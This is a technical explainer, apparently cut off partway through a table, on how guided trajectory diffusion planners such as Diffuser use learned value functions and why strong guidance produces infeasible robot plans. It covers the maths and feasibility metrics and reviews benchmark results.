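# Infeasible plans and value-function exploitation in guided trajectory diffusion

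## How does a trajectory diffusion model make a plan from a learned value function?

A trajectory diffusion model, or diffusion planner, is a generative model that produces a whole plan at once, as a sequence of future states and actions for a robot or other controlled system. It starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise in small steps. The model learns from recorded behaviour, so its plans resemble the recordings. To get plans better than a typical recording, researchers train a second network, a value function, to predict how much reward a plan will collect, and they push every denoising step toward higher predictions, which is called guidance. Strong guidance can produce plans that no real system could carry out, and plans that score well only because the value function overestimates their reward.

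### Learning from recorded data

In reinforcement learning, a system is in a state $s_t$ at each time step (for a robot, its joint angles and velocities). It receives an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques, and moves to the next state according to its dynamics, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each step gives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor just below 1 per step. A value function estimates the expected return from a given starting point.

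A reinforcement learner usually tries actions, sees what happens and adjusts. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting where the learner instead trains on a fixed dataset collected by another policy, possibly an unknown one, and cannot interact with the system until training is over. This is useful where trials are expensive, as on real robots, or dangerous, as in driving or medicine. But if a learned function overrates an action that never occurs in the data, the learner cannot discover the error by trying that action during training.

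*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced diffusion planning with a system named Diffuser. According to the paper, fitting a model to such data to predict the next state from the current state and action, then searching for the action sequence with the highest predicted return, rarely works as described. A powerful optimiser finds the places where the learned model is wrong, and its plans look "more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". Diffuser instead builds the search into the model, so that sampling from the model and planning with it become nearly the same operation. This removes the separate optimiser running against a one-step dynamics model, but Diffuser still optimises against a learned function because the value function that guides it is also learned.

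### Diffuser without guidance

Diffuser represents a plan as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step:

$$\tau = \big[\,\tau_0 \;\; \cdots \;\; \tau_T\,\big], \qquad \tau_t = \begin{bmatrix} s_t \\ a_t \end{bmatrix}$$

The actions are extra rows below the states. For a machine with 11 state variables and 3 action variables, a plan of 32 columns is an array of 448 numbers. The array does not include the dynamics $f$. Anything the model has learned about which state follows which action comes from the recordings.

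Training uses two kinds of time, which the notation keeps apart: subscripts count steps of the plan and superscripts count noise levels. Take a recorded stretch of behaviour $\tau^0$, pick a noise level $i$ between 1 and $N$ at random, draw an array $\epsilon$ of standard Gaussian noise with the same shape, and mix the two:

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_i$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where the array contains almost nothing of the recording. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise from the noisy array and the noise level. Its training loss is the squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2$. The loss does not depend on reward, so Janner and colleagues can reuse one trained model for several tasks in the same environment.

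The noise prediction also gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy plans: $\nabla \log p(\tau^i) \approx -\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}$. The score has the same shape as the plan and points in the direction in which a small change raises the plan's probability fastest. Because $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise that separates the noisy plan from a real trajectory, moving against it leads back toward real trajectories. The same prediction also gives an estimate of the clean plan, $(\tau^i - \sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$, which approximates the average of all the clean plans that could have produced the noisy one (Lee and Choi, 2025, *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*).

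To control a system, Diffuser runs the following loop:

1. Observe the current state $s$ and fill an array $\tau^N$ with Gaussian noise.
2. For $i = N, \dots, 1$, compute from the noise prediction the mean $\mu$ of the next, slightly cleaner array, and draw $\tau^{i-1}$ from a Gaussian with that mean and a preset covariance $\Sigma^i$.
3. After each draw, overwrite the first planned state with $s$, so that the plan begins where the system is.
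4. When the noise is gone, execute the first action, observe the new state and start again.

Step 3 uses inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in missing pixels around known ones. The same technique can set the last state to a goal. In step 4, the agent normally executes only one action from a 32-step plan. Errors in the plan's later columns don't affect the motors directly, but they can still distort the first action because the network generates all the columns together.

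The denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional design that compresses its input and expands it again. Its convolutions run along the time axis, so one denoising step can only make neighbouring columns consistent with each other, and repeated steps spread that consistency over the whole plan. This lets the model combine parts of training trajectories into new plans. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on trajectories that ran in straight lines, and it produced V-shaped paths by joining two of them where they crossed. Because a plan can be new as a whole while every stretch of it resembles the training data, being unlike the training data is an unreliable test of whether a plan is bad.

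The loop is slow because the network runs $N$ times for each plan, with $N$ set to 20 in the locomotion tasks and 100 in block stacking. Janner and colleagues shortened it by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On one walking task, using a tenth of the usual steps reduced performance very little.

### The guided update

Diffuser accounts for reward with its second network, the return predictor $\mathcal{J}_\phi$, which has the structure of the first half of the U-Net and outputs a single number. It trains on noised versions of the same recordings, minimising the squared difference between $\mathcal{J}_\phi(\tau^i)$ and the known return of the clean trajectory $\tau^0$. It trains on noised inputs because the sampler uses it at every noise level, including the early steps when the array is still mostly noise. The method comes from image generation, where *Diffusion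 Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used the gradient of a separate classifier to steer an image model toward a chosen class, a technique called classifier guidance.

Guidance changes only the draw in step 2 of the loop:

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \omega\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla \mathcal{J}_\phi(\mu),\ \Sigma^i\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean that the unguided model would have used. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{J}_\phi(\mu)$ gives the rate at which the predicted return changes with each entry of the array. The covariance $\Sigma^i$ sets how much randomness the step contains. It also scales the gradient, so guidance weakens in the last, cleanest steps, where $\Sigma^i$ is small. The user chooses the guidance scale $\omega$ (Janner and colleagues write it $\alpha$).

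The gradient has entries for both the planned states and the actions, so a guided step can move a planned state toward a region with a higher predicted return even if the planned actions don't lead there. Only the denoising network brings the states and actions back into agreement.

The formula follows from a probabilistic reading of reward. Janner and colleagues treat "this step is optimal" as an event with probability $\exp(r(s_t, a_t))$. The probability that a whole trajectory is optimal is then $\exp(\mathcal{J}(\tau))$, where $\mathcal{J}$ is the sum of its rewards, and conditioning on that event multiplies the model's density by this factor. With the scale included, the target is the tilted distribution

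$$p_\omega(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp(\omega\,\mathcal{J}(\tau))$$

in which $p(\tau)$ is the density that the diffusion model has learned. To get from here to a single denoising step, multiply the step's Gaussian by $\exp(\omega\mathcal{J})$ and replace $\mathcal{J}$ by its tangent at $\mu$. Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean shifted by $\omega\Sigma^i\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$, which is the update above. The step is accurate only where $\mathcal{J}$ bends little over the width of the noise.

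The derivation gives $\omega = 1$, and any other value is chosen by tuning. At $\omega = 0$ the planner imitates the data and ignores reward. Raising $\omega$ shifts weight from plans that are common in the data to plans with high predicted return. Suppose two plans are equally likely under the model and their predicted returns differ by 10. In the tilted distribution, the better plan is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\omega = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\omega = 1$. The sampled plans therefore become less varied as $\omega$ grows. Dhariwal and Nichol found the same trade-off in image generation, where a larger scale concentrated the samples on images with the highest scores from the classifier and made them less diverse.

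If $p(\tau)$ is zero for a trajectory, no value of $\omega$ makes that trajectory possible. The true distribution of recorded trajectories is zero wherever the dynamics forbid a transition, so exact sampling from its tilted version would never produce an infeasible plan. But the learned density only approximates the true one, and the guided steps only approximately sample the tilted distribution, so infeasible plans can still occur.

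Janner and colleagues used a guidance scale of $\omega = 0.1$ in every task except hopper medium-expert, where they used 0.0001. They also had to lower the scale when they shortened the plan, for instance to 0.001 for a horizon of 4 in the half-cheetah tasks. Because $\omega$ multiplies a gradient whose size depends on the units of the return and the steepness of the trained network, the same value can give weak guidance in one task and strong guidance in another, and scales are even harder to compare across papers.

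### Ranking finished plans

A planner can also use a value function without its gradient, by sampling many plans and executing the one with the highest predicted value. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this method Monte Carlo sampling with selection and includes it in a comparison of more than 6,000 trained models. The paper's planner, Diffusion Veteran, samples a batch of unguided plans made of states only and ranks them with a value function trained on noise-free state sequences. It then passes the first transition of the top-ranked plan to an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action leading from one state to the next. The value function only chooses among the plans the diffusion model generates and never alters them, though it can still choose poorly.

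The two methods are easy to combine. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that generates several guided candidates from the current state, executes the one with the highest predicted return, and repeats this from the next state. Classifier-free guidance instead gives the diffusion model a desired return as an extra input, so it needs no separate gradient.

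Since Diffuser, some planners have generated only states and inferred the actions. Others have planned in a compressed latent space, split long horizons into subgoals, or adapted to new tasks from context. *DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) proposes a planner that uses a diffusion policy, a model that generates only the current action, to choose the action that carries out the planned step.

### The benchmark tasks

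Most experiments on these planners use *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a collection of recorded datasets paired with simulators for testing. The simulator gives the real return, the reward the system collects, which can be compared with the return the value function predicted. Block stacking, the last row below, is a separate suite that Janner and colleagues built for Diffuser.

| Tasks | Goal | Recorded data | Score of 100 |
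|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball through a flat maze to a fixed goal | A controller travelling between randomly chosen goals | That controller's performance |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through the same mazes, with reward only at the goal | A walking policy following waypoints | An estimate of the maximum |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Make a simulated hopper, half-cheetah or walker run fast | Policies at different stages of training | A trained soft actor-critic agent (a standard online method) |
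| Block stacking | Stack blocks with a robot arm, freely or in a given order, or rearrange them | 10,000 demonstrations from a conventional planner | A perfectly executed stack |

Among the locomotion datasets, "medium" holds a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early, "medium-replay" holds all the data collected while training the policy to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts.

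D4RL results come as normalised scores:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of zero is the average return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. The reference for 100 varies between suites, so equal scores in two suites do not mean equal competence. In AntMaze, the score is roughly a success rate. In Maze2D, Diffuser beat the reference controller, scoring between 113.9 and 123.0 on the three maze sizes.

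Those Maze2D scores, however, don't measure the effect of value guidance. Janner and colleagues set the start and goal by inpainting, let the model fill in the path, and executed the result as a fixed plan. They used the guided update in their locomotion runs, where Diffuser averaged 77.5 over nine datasets, compared with 51.9 for plain imitation of the recordings. Diffuser did poorly on the medium and large AntMaze datasets, where Lu and colleagues list an average of 13.3 for it, taken from earlier work, and 83.2 for Diffusion Veteran.

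Janner and colleagues tested block stacking both with and without guidance. For free stacking, they sampled the model without guidance, and it scored 58.7. For stacking in a given order and for rearrangement, they added one guide that rewarded a matching final state and another that rewarded contact between arm and block, and the scores were 45.6 and 58.9. Because the tasks differ, these scores do not isolate the effect of guidance. However, the unguided model fell 41 points short of a perfect stack, and guidance cannot have caused that shortfall.

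## What makes a plan infeasible?

The block-stacking scores show that an unguided Diffuser often fails, but they don't show what was wrong with its plans. Papers use "infeasible", "artifact" and "off-manifold" almost interchangeably, although these words cover three different cases. A plan can contain a transition that no action could produce. It can contain possible states but the wrong actions for reaching them. Or it can be unlike the recordings, which isn't always a fault.

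### Definitions

Whether a transition is possible depends on the reachable set, which Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *DDAT*, define as every state the system can be in one step after $s_t$:

$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \{\, f(s_t, a) : a \in \mathcal{A} \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed actions, for instance all torques within the motors' limits. A plan is infeasible if $s_{t+1}$ lies outside $\mathcal{R}(s_t)$ for at least one step $t$. Feasibility depends only on the planned states, so changing the planned actions cannot make an infeasible plan feasible.

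A plan has a state-action mismatch if every $s_{t+1}$ lies in $\mathcal{R}(s_t)$ but $f(s_t, a_t) \neq s_{t+1}$ at some step $t$. Diffuser executes the first action in its plan, so a mismatch at the first step sends the system to a state other than the planned one. Diffusion Veteran generates only states, so its plans cannot have this mismatch.

A plan is out-of-distribution if it is far from the recorded trajectories under some chosen distance. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on the dataset. Recording more behaviour can turn an unusual plan into an ordinary one, but it doesn't change which transitions are possible.

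*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) describes three nested sets for plans made of states only. The largest contains all arrays of the right shape. The next, the kinematic manifold, contains the trajectories that respect the robot's physical constraints. The smallest, the data manifold, contains the kinds of behaviour found in the demonstrations. When the array also holds actions, as in Diffuser, the middle set becomes two nested sets. The larger contains arrays whose states are possible, even if the listed actions would not produce them, and the smaller contains only those whose actions do.

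The nesting holds for the data manifold but not for the region around it. Yang and colleagues assume that recorded trajectories fall within a small distance $\delta$ of the data manifold with high probability. A band of that width extends outside the set of possible trajectories, because that set is extremely thin. Bouvier and colleagues' hopper has 12 state variables and 3 action variables, so the states it can reach in one step from any given state form a set of at most 3 dimensions in a 12-dimensional space. A small random error in the planned next state will almost certainly put it outside that set. Nearly every plan that a network generates for such a robot is therefore infeasible in the strict sense, so it is more useful to measure how far a plan is from being feasible.

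### Four test cases

| Plan | Could some actions produce it? | Do the listed actions produce it? | Is it like the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path through a maze wall that joins two familiar corridors | No | No | Yes, except at the wall |
| A rare but possible shortcut | Yes | Yes, if the actions fit | Only slightly |
| A robot arm that jumps between two positions | No | No | Each position is, the jump is not |
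| A correct state path with wrong actions | Yes | No | The states are, their pairing with the actions is not |

Walls are part of the maze's dynamics. A ball pushed into a wall stops there, so no force can carry it through. In *Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer*, Wang, Oba and colleagues (2023) argue that a plan that crosses a wall can't be repaired by replacing every planned state and action with the nearest recorded pair. The points inside the wall move to one side or the other, and a ball that follows the new plan gets stuck against the wall. Every point in the new plan comes from the recordings, but one transition still jumps across the wall, so checking states one at a time cannot establish that a plan is feasible.

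Shortcuts are a problem for tests that judge a plan's feasibility by its familiarity. In Maze2D, Lee and Choi found that Diffuser sometimes missed feasible shortcuts. Pushing sampling toward regions where the model's density is low produced more of them, but it also produced routes through walls.

The jumping arm comes from the stacking task that uses no value function. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) shows Diffuser plans in which the arm "suddenly teleports" from its initial position, grabs a block that lies under other blocks, or switches from one held block to another. As with the wall, these plans are infeasible because of their transitions.

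A plan with correct states and wrong actions might show a ball rolling smoothly down a corridor while the listed forces point backwards. An inverse-dynamics model could repair this plan by recovering suitable forces from the states, but it could not repair the wall-crossing plan this way. According to Bouvier and colleagues, errors in the actions are to be expected because action sequences vary more and are less smooth than state sequences, which makes them harder to predict.

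### Measuring feasibility

The most direct measure of infeasibility is the dynamics error, which is the distance between the planned next state and the state a simulator reaches by applying the planned action in the planned current state. Lee and Choi report the squared error for Diffuser on the locomotion tasks. On the medium datasets it was 0.024 for the hopper, 0.352 for the half-cheetah and 0.395 for the walker, and on the more varied medium-replay datasets it was about twice as large for each robot. The errors are hard to compare between robots because each one adds up errors in quantities with different units. A large error can also mean either that the planned next state is impossible or that it is possible but paired with the wrong action.

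Bouvier and colleagues remove that ambiguity by searching for the best action instead of using the planned one:

$$\text{SAE}(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \| s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a) \|$$

This statewise admissibility error is the distance from the planned next state to the reachable set. It can't exceed the unsquared dynamics error if the planned action is allowed. If the statewise error is near zero and the dynamics error is large, the plan has a mismatch between its states and actions. The statewise error ignores the planned actions, so using it alone would miss the problem with the ball whose forces point backwards. Computing it also requires a simulator that can start from any planned state, and a numerical search whose own error is small compared with the error being measured. A yes-or-no test of membership in the reachable set has the same requirements and gives less information,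 because almost every generated transition fails it.

Averages of either error can hide the worst faults. If one of the 127 transitions in a 128-step stacking plan is a jump with an error of 1 and the others are perfect, the mean is below 0.01. An average also weights all transitions equally, although a planner that replans at every step executes only the first. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes a "feasibility gap" in which plans with high predicted value can begin with implausible steps, and treats feasibility as a signal separate from value.

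Bouvier and colleagues also report a cumulative error for the whole plan. Starting from the first state, they repeatedly move to the reachable state closest to the next planned one, then measure how far the resulting trajectory ends up from the plan. This captures how small errors compound. But choosing the closest state at each step can lead to a poor trajectory later. In one hopper example, a similar step-by-step procedure drifted far from the plan even though a recorded trajectory, which is feasible by construction, stayed close to it throughout. The cumulative error is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest feasible trajectory, and it can be much larger than that distance.

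In mazes, researchers usually count wall crossings, which requires only a map. Lee and Choi pick a random start and goal, sample several plans between them, and mark the pair if any plan crosses a wall. The fraction of pairs marked grows with the number of plans sampled, so it is not the share of plans that cross. For Diffuser on the large maze, it rises from 0.50 with ten plans to 0.66 with thirty. If every plan had the same independent chance of crossing, 0.50 at ten plans would imply a chance of about 7% per plan and a marked fraction of about 0.88 at thirty. The observed fraction is lower, which suggests that crossings are concentrated in certain pairs. Counting crossings misses every other fault, such as a turn too sharp for the ball's speed or a force that doesn't match the planned motion.

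The last common measure is nearest-neighbour distance to the data. The realism score, which comes from image generation, divides each recorded trajectory's distance to its $k$-th nearest recorded neighbour by its distance to the plan, and takes the largest ratio. A score above 1 means the plan is closer to at least one recording than that recording's $k$-th nearest neighbour is. Lee and Choi sampled 100,000 Diffuser plans and found average scores of 1.23 to 1.40 on the three mazes. The average on the large maze was 1.36, although half of its start-goal pairs had at least one wall-crossing plan among ten.

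Comparing a plan with recorded trajectories can miss infeasible plans and flag feasible ones. A plan for the large maze has 384 steps with 6 numbers each, or 2,304 entries, and a short passage through a wall may change only a few of them. A feasible route that combines parts of recorded trajectories in a new way can differ from every recording in most of its entries. Lee and colleagues found that ranking plans by the restoration gap, which uses the diffusion model itself, predicted performance in the large maze better than ranking them by realism or a related rarity score.

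### Why an unguided model produces infeasible plans

The training loss doesn't depend on the dynamics, so an error of a given size adds the same amount to the loss whether or not it makes the next state unreachable. Bouvier and colleagues, who criticise Diffuser on this point, measured the consequences in models that imitate recorded trajectories without a value function. Over 100 sampled trajectories, the statewise error was 0.11 for the hopper, 0.31 for the walker and 0.28 for the half-cheetah. The same test gave an error of 0.00007 on feasible hopper trajectories, so almost none of the error comes from the measurement. For a simulated quadcopter, a model that generated states and actions together had an error of 0.32, against 0.26 for one that generated states alone, so adding actions did not make the states more consistent with the dynamics. These models were trained on only hundreds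 of trajectories, and larger datasets might reduce the errors. A standard diffusion model also failed to walk a real four-legged robot through a corridor of cones when the robot had to follow one plan without replanning.

A second cause appears when the data form separate groups, such as routes that pass an obstacle on the left and routes that pass it on the right. Suppose a single number $x$ describes the route, with recorded routes at $x = -1$ and $x = +1$ in equal numbers and an obstacle at 0. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to a route, the best estimate of the clean route in the squared-error sense is

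$$\mathbb{E}[x^0 \mid x] = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

At high noise the estimate is close to 0, in the middle of the obstacle, which is harmless because later steps can still move the sample to either side. As the noise falls, the exact estimate must switch sides more abruptly, and at $\sigma = 0.1$ its slope at the midpoint is 100. A network that has learned a gentler slope gives estimates between the groups when $x$ is near 0, and some samples can finish there.

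*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) reports this effect in diffusion models trained on simple distributions with several peaks. The models generated samples between neighbouring peaks, where the real distribution has negligible probability. More training data reduced the number of these samples, and they were much rarer between distant peaks than between close ones. The experiments did not involve planning, but two corridors on either side of a thin wall are similarly close together.

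Diffusion planners partly depend on the learned score being imperfect. A network that minimised the training loss exactly on a finite set of recordings would generate only those recordings. Diffuser produces V-shaped paths because its network generalises beyond the recordings, but the same generalisation can produce a plan that joins two corridors through a wall. Lee and colleagues point out that Diffuser relies entirely on the generative model and cannot correct a plan where the score estimate is poor.

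Poor estimates are most likely for requests that the data don't cover. Wang and colleagues found that plans often cut through walls when the start and goal were absent from the training data, and that even small changes to either could cause this. Their success rates are less clear evidence. Diffuser reached the goal in every run of their basic maze, but its success on a pick-and-place task fell from 92% to 47% when they added a wall. Part of that drop may reflect a harder task. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes a similar failure in long plans built from several overlapping pieces. In one example, a nine-piece plan for a four-legged robot in a giant maze has the correct start and goal, but its second piece passes through a wall, probably because the sampler coordinated the pieces poorly.

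Wall-crossing counts, like Diffuser's Maze2D scores, usually come from tests without a value gradient, so they don't measure the effect of guidance. Lee and Choi name inaccurate guidance as the primary cause of infeasible plans, but their wall-crossing test gave the planner only a start and a goal, so it measures a baseline failure rate. Measuring how much guidance adds to that rate requires changing $\omega$ while keeping the model, start and goal the same.

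## Why does stronger guidance push plans away from the data?

Raising $\omega$ in the tilted distribution $p(\tau)\exp(\omega\mathcal{J}(\tau))$ moves plans, and whether they become infeasible depends on the direction they move in. If the recorded plans are Gaussian and the value function is linear, this direction can be calculated exactly. Plans then move mostly in directions in which the recorded plans already vary, and very little in directions in which the dynamics prevent variation. Real planners lose much of this protection because they only approximate the tilted distribution, and their errors grow with $\omega$.

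### A case with an exact answer

Suppose plans have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the value function is $\mathcal{J}(\tau) = g^\top \tau$, so its gradient is $g$ everywhere. Multiplying the Gaussian density by $\exp(\omega g^\top\tau)$ and completing the square gives

$$p_\omega = \mathcal{N}(m + \omega\Sigma g,\ \Sigma)$$

The cloud keeps its shape and moves by $\omega\Sigma g$. Because the covariance multiplies the gradient, a steep gradient has little effect in a direction where the data barely vary.

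Take two such directions. One has variance 1 and might be a robot's running speed. The other has variance 0.0001 and might be the mismatch between the planned position and the position that the planned velocity implies. The dynamics keep this mismatch close to zero in every recording. Let $g = (1, 5)$, so that the value function wrongly rates a unit of mismatch five times as highly as a unit of speed. Then $\Sigma g = (1, 0.0005)$, and the plans move as follows:

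| $\omega$ | Shift in speed | Shift in mismatch | Speed, in standard deviations | Mismatch, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |

At $\omega = 10$ the average plan is ten standard deviations faster than the average recording. No dataset would contain anything like it, but its mismatch is still ordinary. The mismatch supplies only about 0.25% of the gain in predicted return, although the value function is steepest in that direction. At $\omega = 100$ even an exact sampler moves plans five standard deviations in the thin direction. If the variance in that direction were exactly zero, plans would not move in it at any $\omega$. This is true of a system with linear dynamics and no noise, whose possible trajectories all lie in a flat subspace.

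The shift ends where the guidance term, $\omega g$, balances the score of the Gaussian, $-\Sigma^{-1}(\tau - m)$, which pulls back toward $m$. This pull is 1 per unit of displacement in speed and 10,000 per unit of mismatch.

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, prove a more general version of this result. They study a procedure that repeatedly samples with guidance, measures the gradient of the objective $f$ at the samples' mean, and updates the guidance. For a concave $f$ and a score network that is linear in its input, the mean approaches the maximum of

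$$f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. The penalty is strongest in directions where the data vary least. With a linear $f$, the maximum lies at $\mu + \Sigma g/\lambda$, which is the shift above with $\omega = 1/\lambda$.

A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so the formula allows any speed. A real robot has torque limits and a fastest possible gait, and an exact sampler of its true distribution would concentrate samples near that limit as $\omega$ grew. A learned model is trained on no speeds beyond the fastest recording, so its density there depends on how the network extrapolates.

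### Errors in the score and in the step size

The balance between push and pull depends on the network having learned the right pull. If it learned a standard deviation of 0.05 for the mismatch when the true value is 0.01, its pull is 25 times too weak, and guidance moves the mismatch 25 times as far, by $1.25\omega$ true standard deviations. The same error gives the network's plans a typical mismatch of five true standard deviations even without guidance, so the extra shift would be hard to notice at $\omega = 1$. At $\omega = 10$, the shift is 12.5 true standard deviations, larger than the mismatch already present.

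The score is also least reliable where guidance sends plans. At a noise level of 0.1, nearly all noisy training plans have a mismatch below 0.3 in absolute value. If guidance moves a plan to a mismatch of 1, the correct pull is about 100, but the network was trained on almost no examples there, so its output could be far from that value.

Large guidance steps also push plans away from the data. Guidance moves the mean of a denoising step by $\omega\Sigma^i g$. If $\Sigma^i$ equals $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the shift is $\omega\sigma\|g\|$ times the width of the step's own noise. In the example, $\|g\|$ is about 5.1, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the shift is about half a noise width at $\omega = 1$ and five noise widths at $\omega = 10$. A plan that moves this far in one step lands outside the region where the denoiser was trained for the next step. Using more, smaller denoising steps would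 reduce the error but slow planning.

Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, report a failure of this kind in a setting where theory specifies the correct guidance strength. They estimate how well a new policy would perform, using only data that a different policy collected. Their method guides a diffusion model of the recorded trajectories with the gradient of

$$\sum_t \log\pi(a_t|s_t) - \sum_t\log\beta(a_t|s_t)$$

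where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ the one that collected the data. At full strength, the tilted distribution is exactly the distribution of trajectories that the new policy would produce. These trajectories obey the same dynamics as the recordings, so exact sampling could not make them infeasible. In practice, Goli and colleagues warn that full strength can push samples too far from the recorded behaviour, producing infeasible trajectories or instability. They usually give the second sum a smaller weight than the first. The infeasible trajectories must therefore come from approximations in the model or the sampler.

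### The correct gradient for a noisy plan

The tilted distribution describes clean plans, but the sampler needs a gradient at every noise level. To find it, start with plans from the tilted distribution and add noise. Their density at noise level $i$ is

$$p_\omega(\tau^i) = \frac{1}{Z}\int q(\tau^i|\tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)\,e^{\omega\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}\,d\tau^0$$

where $q(\tau^i|\tau^0)$ is the density of the noisy plan given the clean one and $Z$ is a normalising constant. Bayes' rule turns $q(\tau^i|\tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)$ into $p(\tau^i)\,p(\tau^0|\tau^i)$. The factor $p(\tau^i)$ doesn't depend on $\tau^0$ and comes out of the integral:

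$$p_\omega(\tau^i) = \frac{p(\tau^i)}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\omega\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}\,\big|\,\tau^i\big]$$

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

$$\nabla\log p_\omega(\tau^i) = \nabla\log p(\tau^i) + \nabla\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\omega\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}\,\big|\,\tau^i\big]$$

The first term is the score that the diffusion model learns. The second is the exact intermediate guidance, which averages over all the clean plans that could have produced the noisy one. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen et al., 2023) derives it. At the highest noise level, nearly any clean plan could have produced the noisy one, so the average is almost the same for every noisy plan and the guidance almost vanishes. At the lowest level, the guidance approaches $\omega\nabla\mathcal{J}$.

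In the Gaussian example, the exact guidance for a direction with variance $v$ and value gradient $g$ is

$$\omega g\,\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_i}\,v}{\alpha_i v + 1 - \alpha_i}$$

At $\alpha_i = 0.5$, where the plan is half signal and half noise by variance, this comes to $0.71\omega$ for speed and $0.0007\omega$ for mismatch. The gradient of the clean value function is $\omega$ for speed and $5\omega$ for mismatch, so a planner that applies that function directly to noisy plans would push the mismatch about 7,000 times too hard at this noise level.

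Later denoising steps undo much of this excess, but not all of it. With a perfect score and very many small steps, the final displacement under the raw gradient is the exact shift $\omega v g$ multiplied by

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{ds}{(v+s)\sqrt{1+s}}$$

where $s = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the ratio of noise to signal. This factor is 2 for speed and 10.6 for mismatch. At $\omega = 10$ the mismatch ends 5.3 standard deviations from its mean, compared with 0.5 under exact guidance. Using the wrong gradient weakens the protection most in the thin direction, where it matters most.

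Guo and colleagues analyse the same error for data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. They consider a linear objective whose gradient is perpendicular to the subspace. This gradient would have no effect on an exact sampler, since $\Sigma g = 0$. They prove that guiding with the raw gradient moves the samples' mean off the subspace by an amount proportional to the guidance strength. Their bound applies shortly before the end of denoising, so an accurate score could still pull the samples back in the final steps.

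Their remedy estimates the clean sample from the noisy one, evaluates the objective on that estimate, and differentiates through the estimate. If the score is exact, the resulting gradient lies in the subspace, whatever the objective's gradient is. They tested both kinds of guidance on simulated data from a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, using a trained U-Net as the score network. The raw gradient produced substantially larger errors off the subspace. Both kinds of guidance used the same pretrained score network, so the difference can be attributed to the gradient.

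The same problem arises in driving. *Optimizing Diffusion Models for Joint Trajectory Prediction and Controllable Generation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) notes that costs defined for clean trajectories can cause numerical instability when a sampler evaluates them on noisy ones. Estimating the clean trajectory first avoids this but requires slow backpropagation through the whole diffusion network.

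### What Diffuser's value network learns instead

Diffuser trains its return predictor on noisy plans, so it avoids the raw-gradient error. But its squared-error loss has a different optimum from the one the derivation requires. The best prediction in the squared-error sense is the conditional average, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)\,|\,\tau^i]$. Exact guidance instead needs the logarithm of the average exponential. Expanding that logarithm in powers of $\omega$ shows how the two are related:

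$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\omega\mathcal{J}}\,\big|\,\tau^i\big] = \omega\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}\,|\,\tau^i] + \frac{\omega^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathcal{J}\,|\,\tau^i] + \dots$$

Diffuser's guidance uses only the gradient of the first term. The leading error is proportional to $\omega^2$, so it grows faster than the guidance as $\omega$ increases. This error depends on how the uncertainty about the return changes from one noisy plan to another, and it is zero if the uncertainty is the same for every noisy plan.

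The routes to the left and right of an obstacle, from the previous section, give a simple case. Suppose the two routes are equally common and the right one has a return higher by $R$. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a given noisy plan came from the right route. Both kinds of guidance push the plan in the direction that increases $\pi$, but with different strengths. The table gives the exact guidance divided by the squared-error guidance:

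| Probability that the plan came from the right route | $\omega R = 0.1$ | $\omega R = 1$ | $\omega R = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
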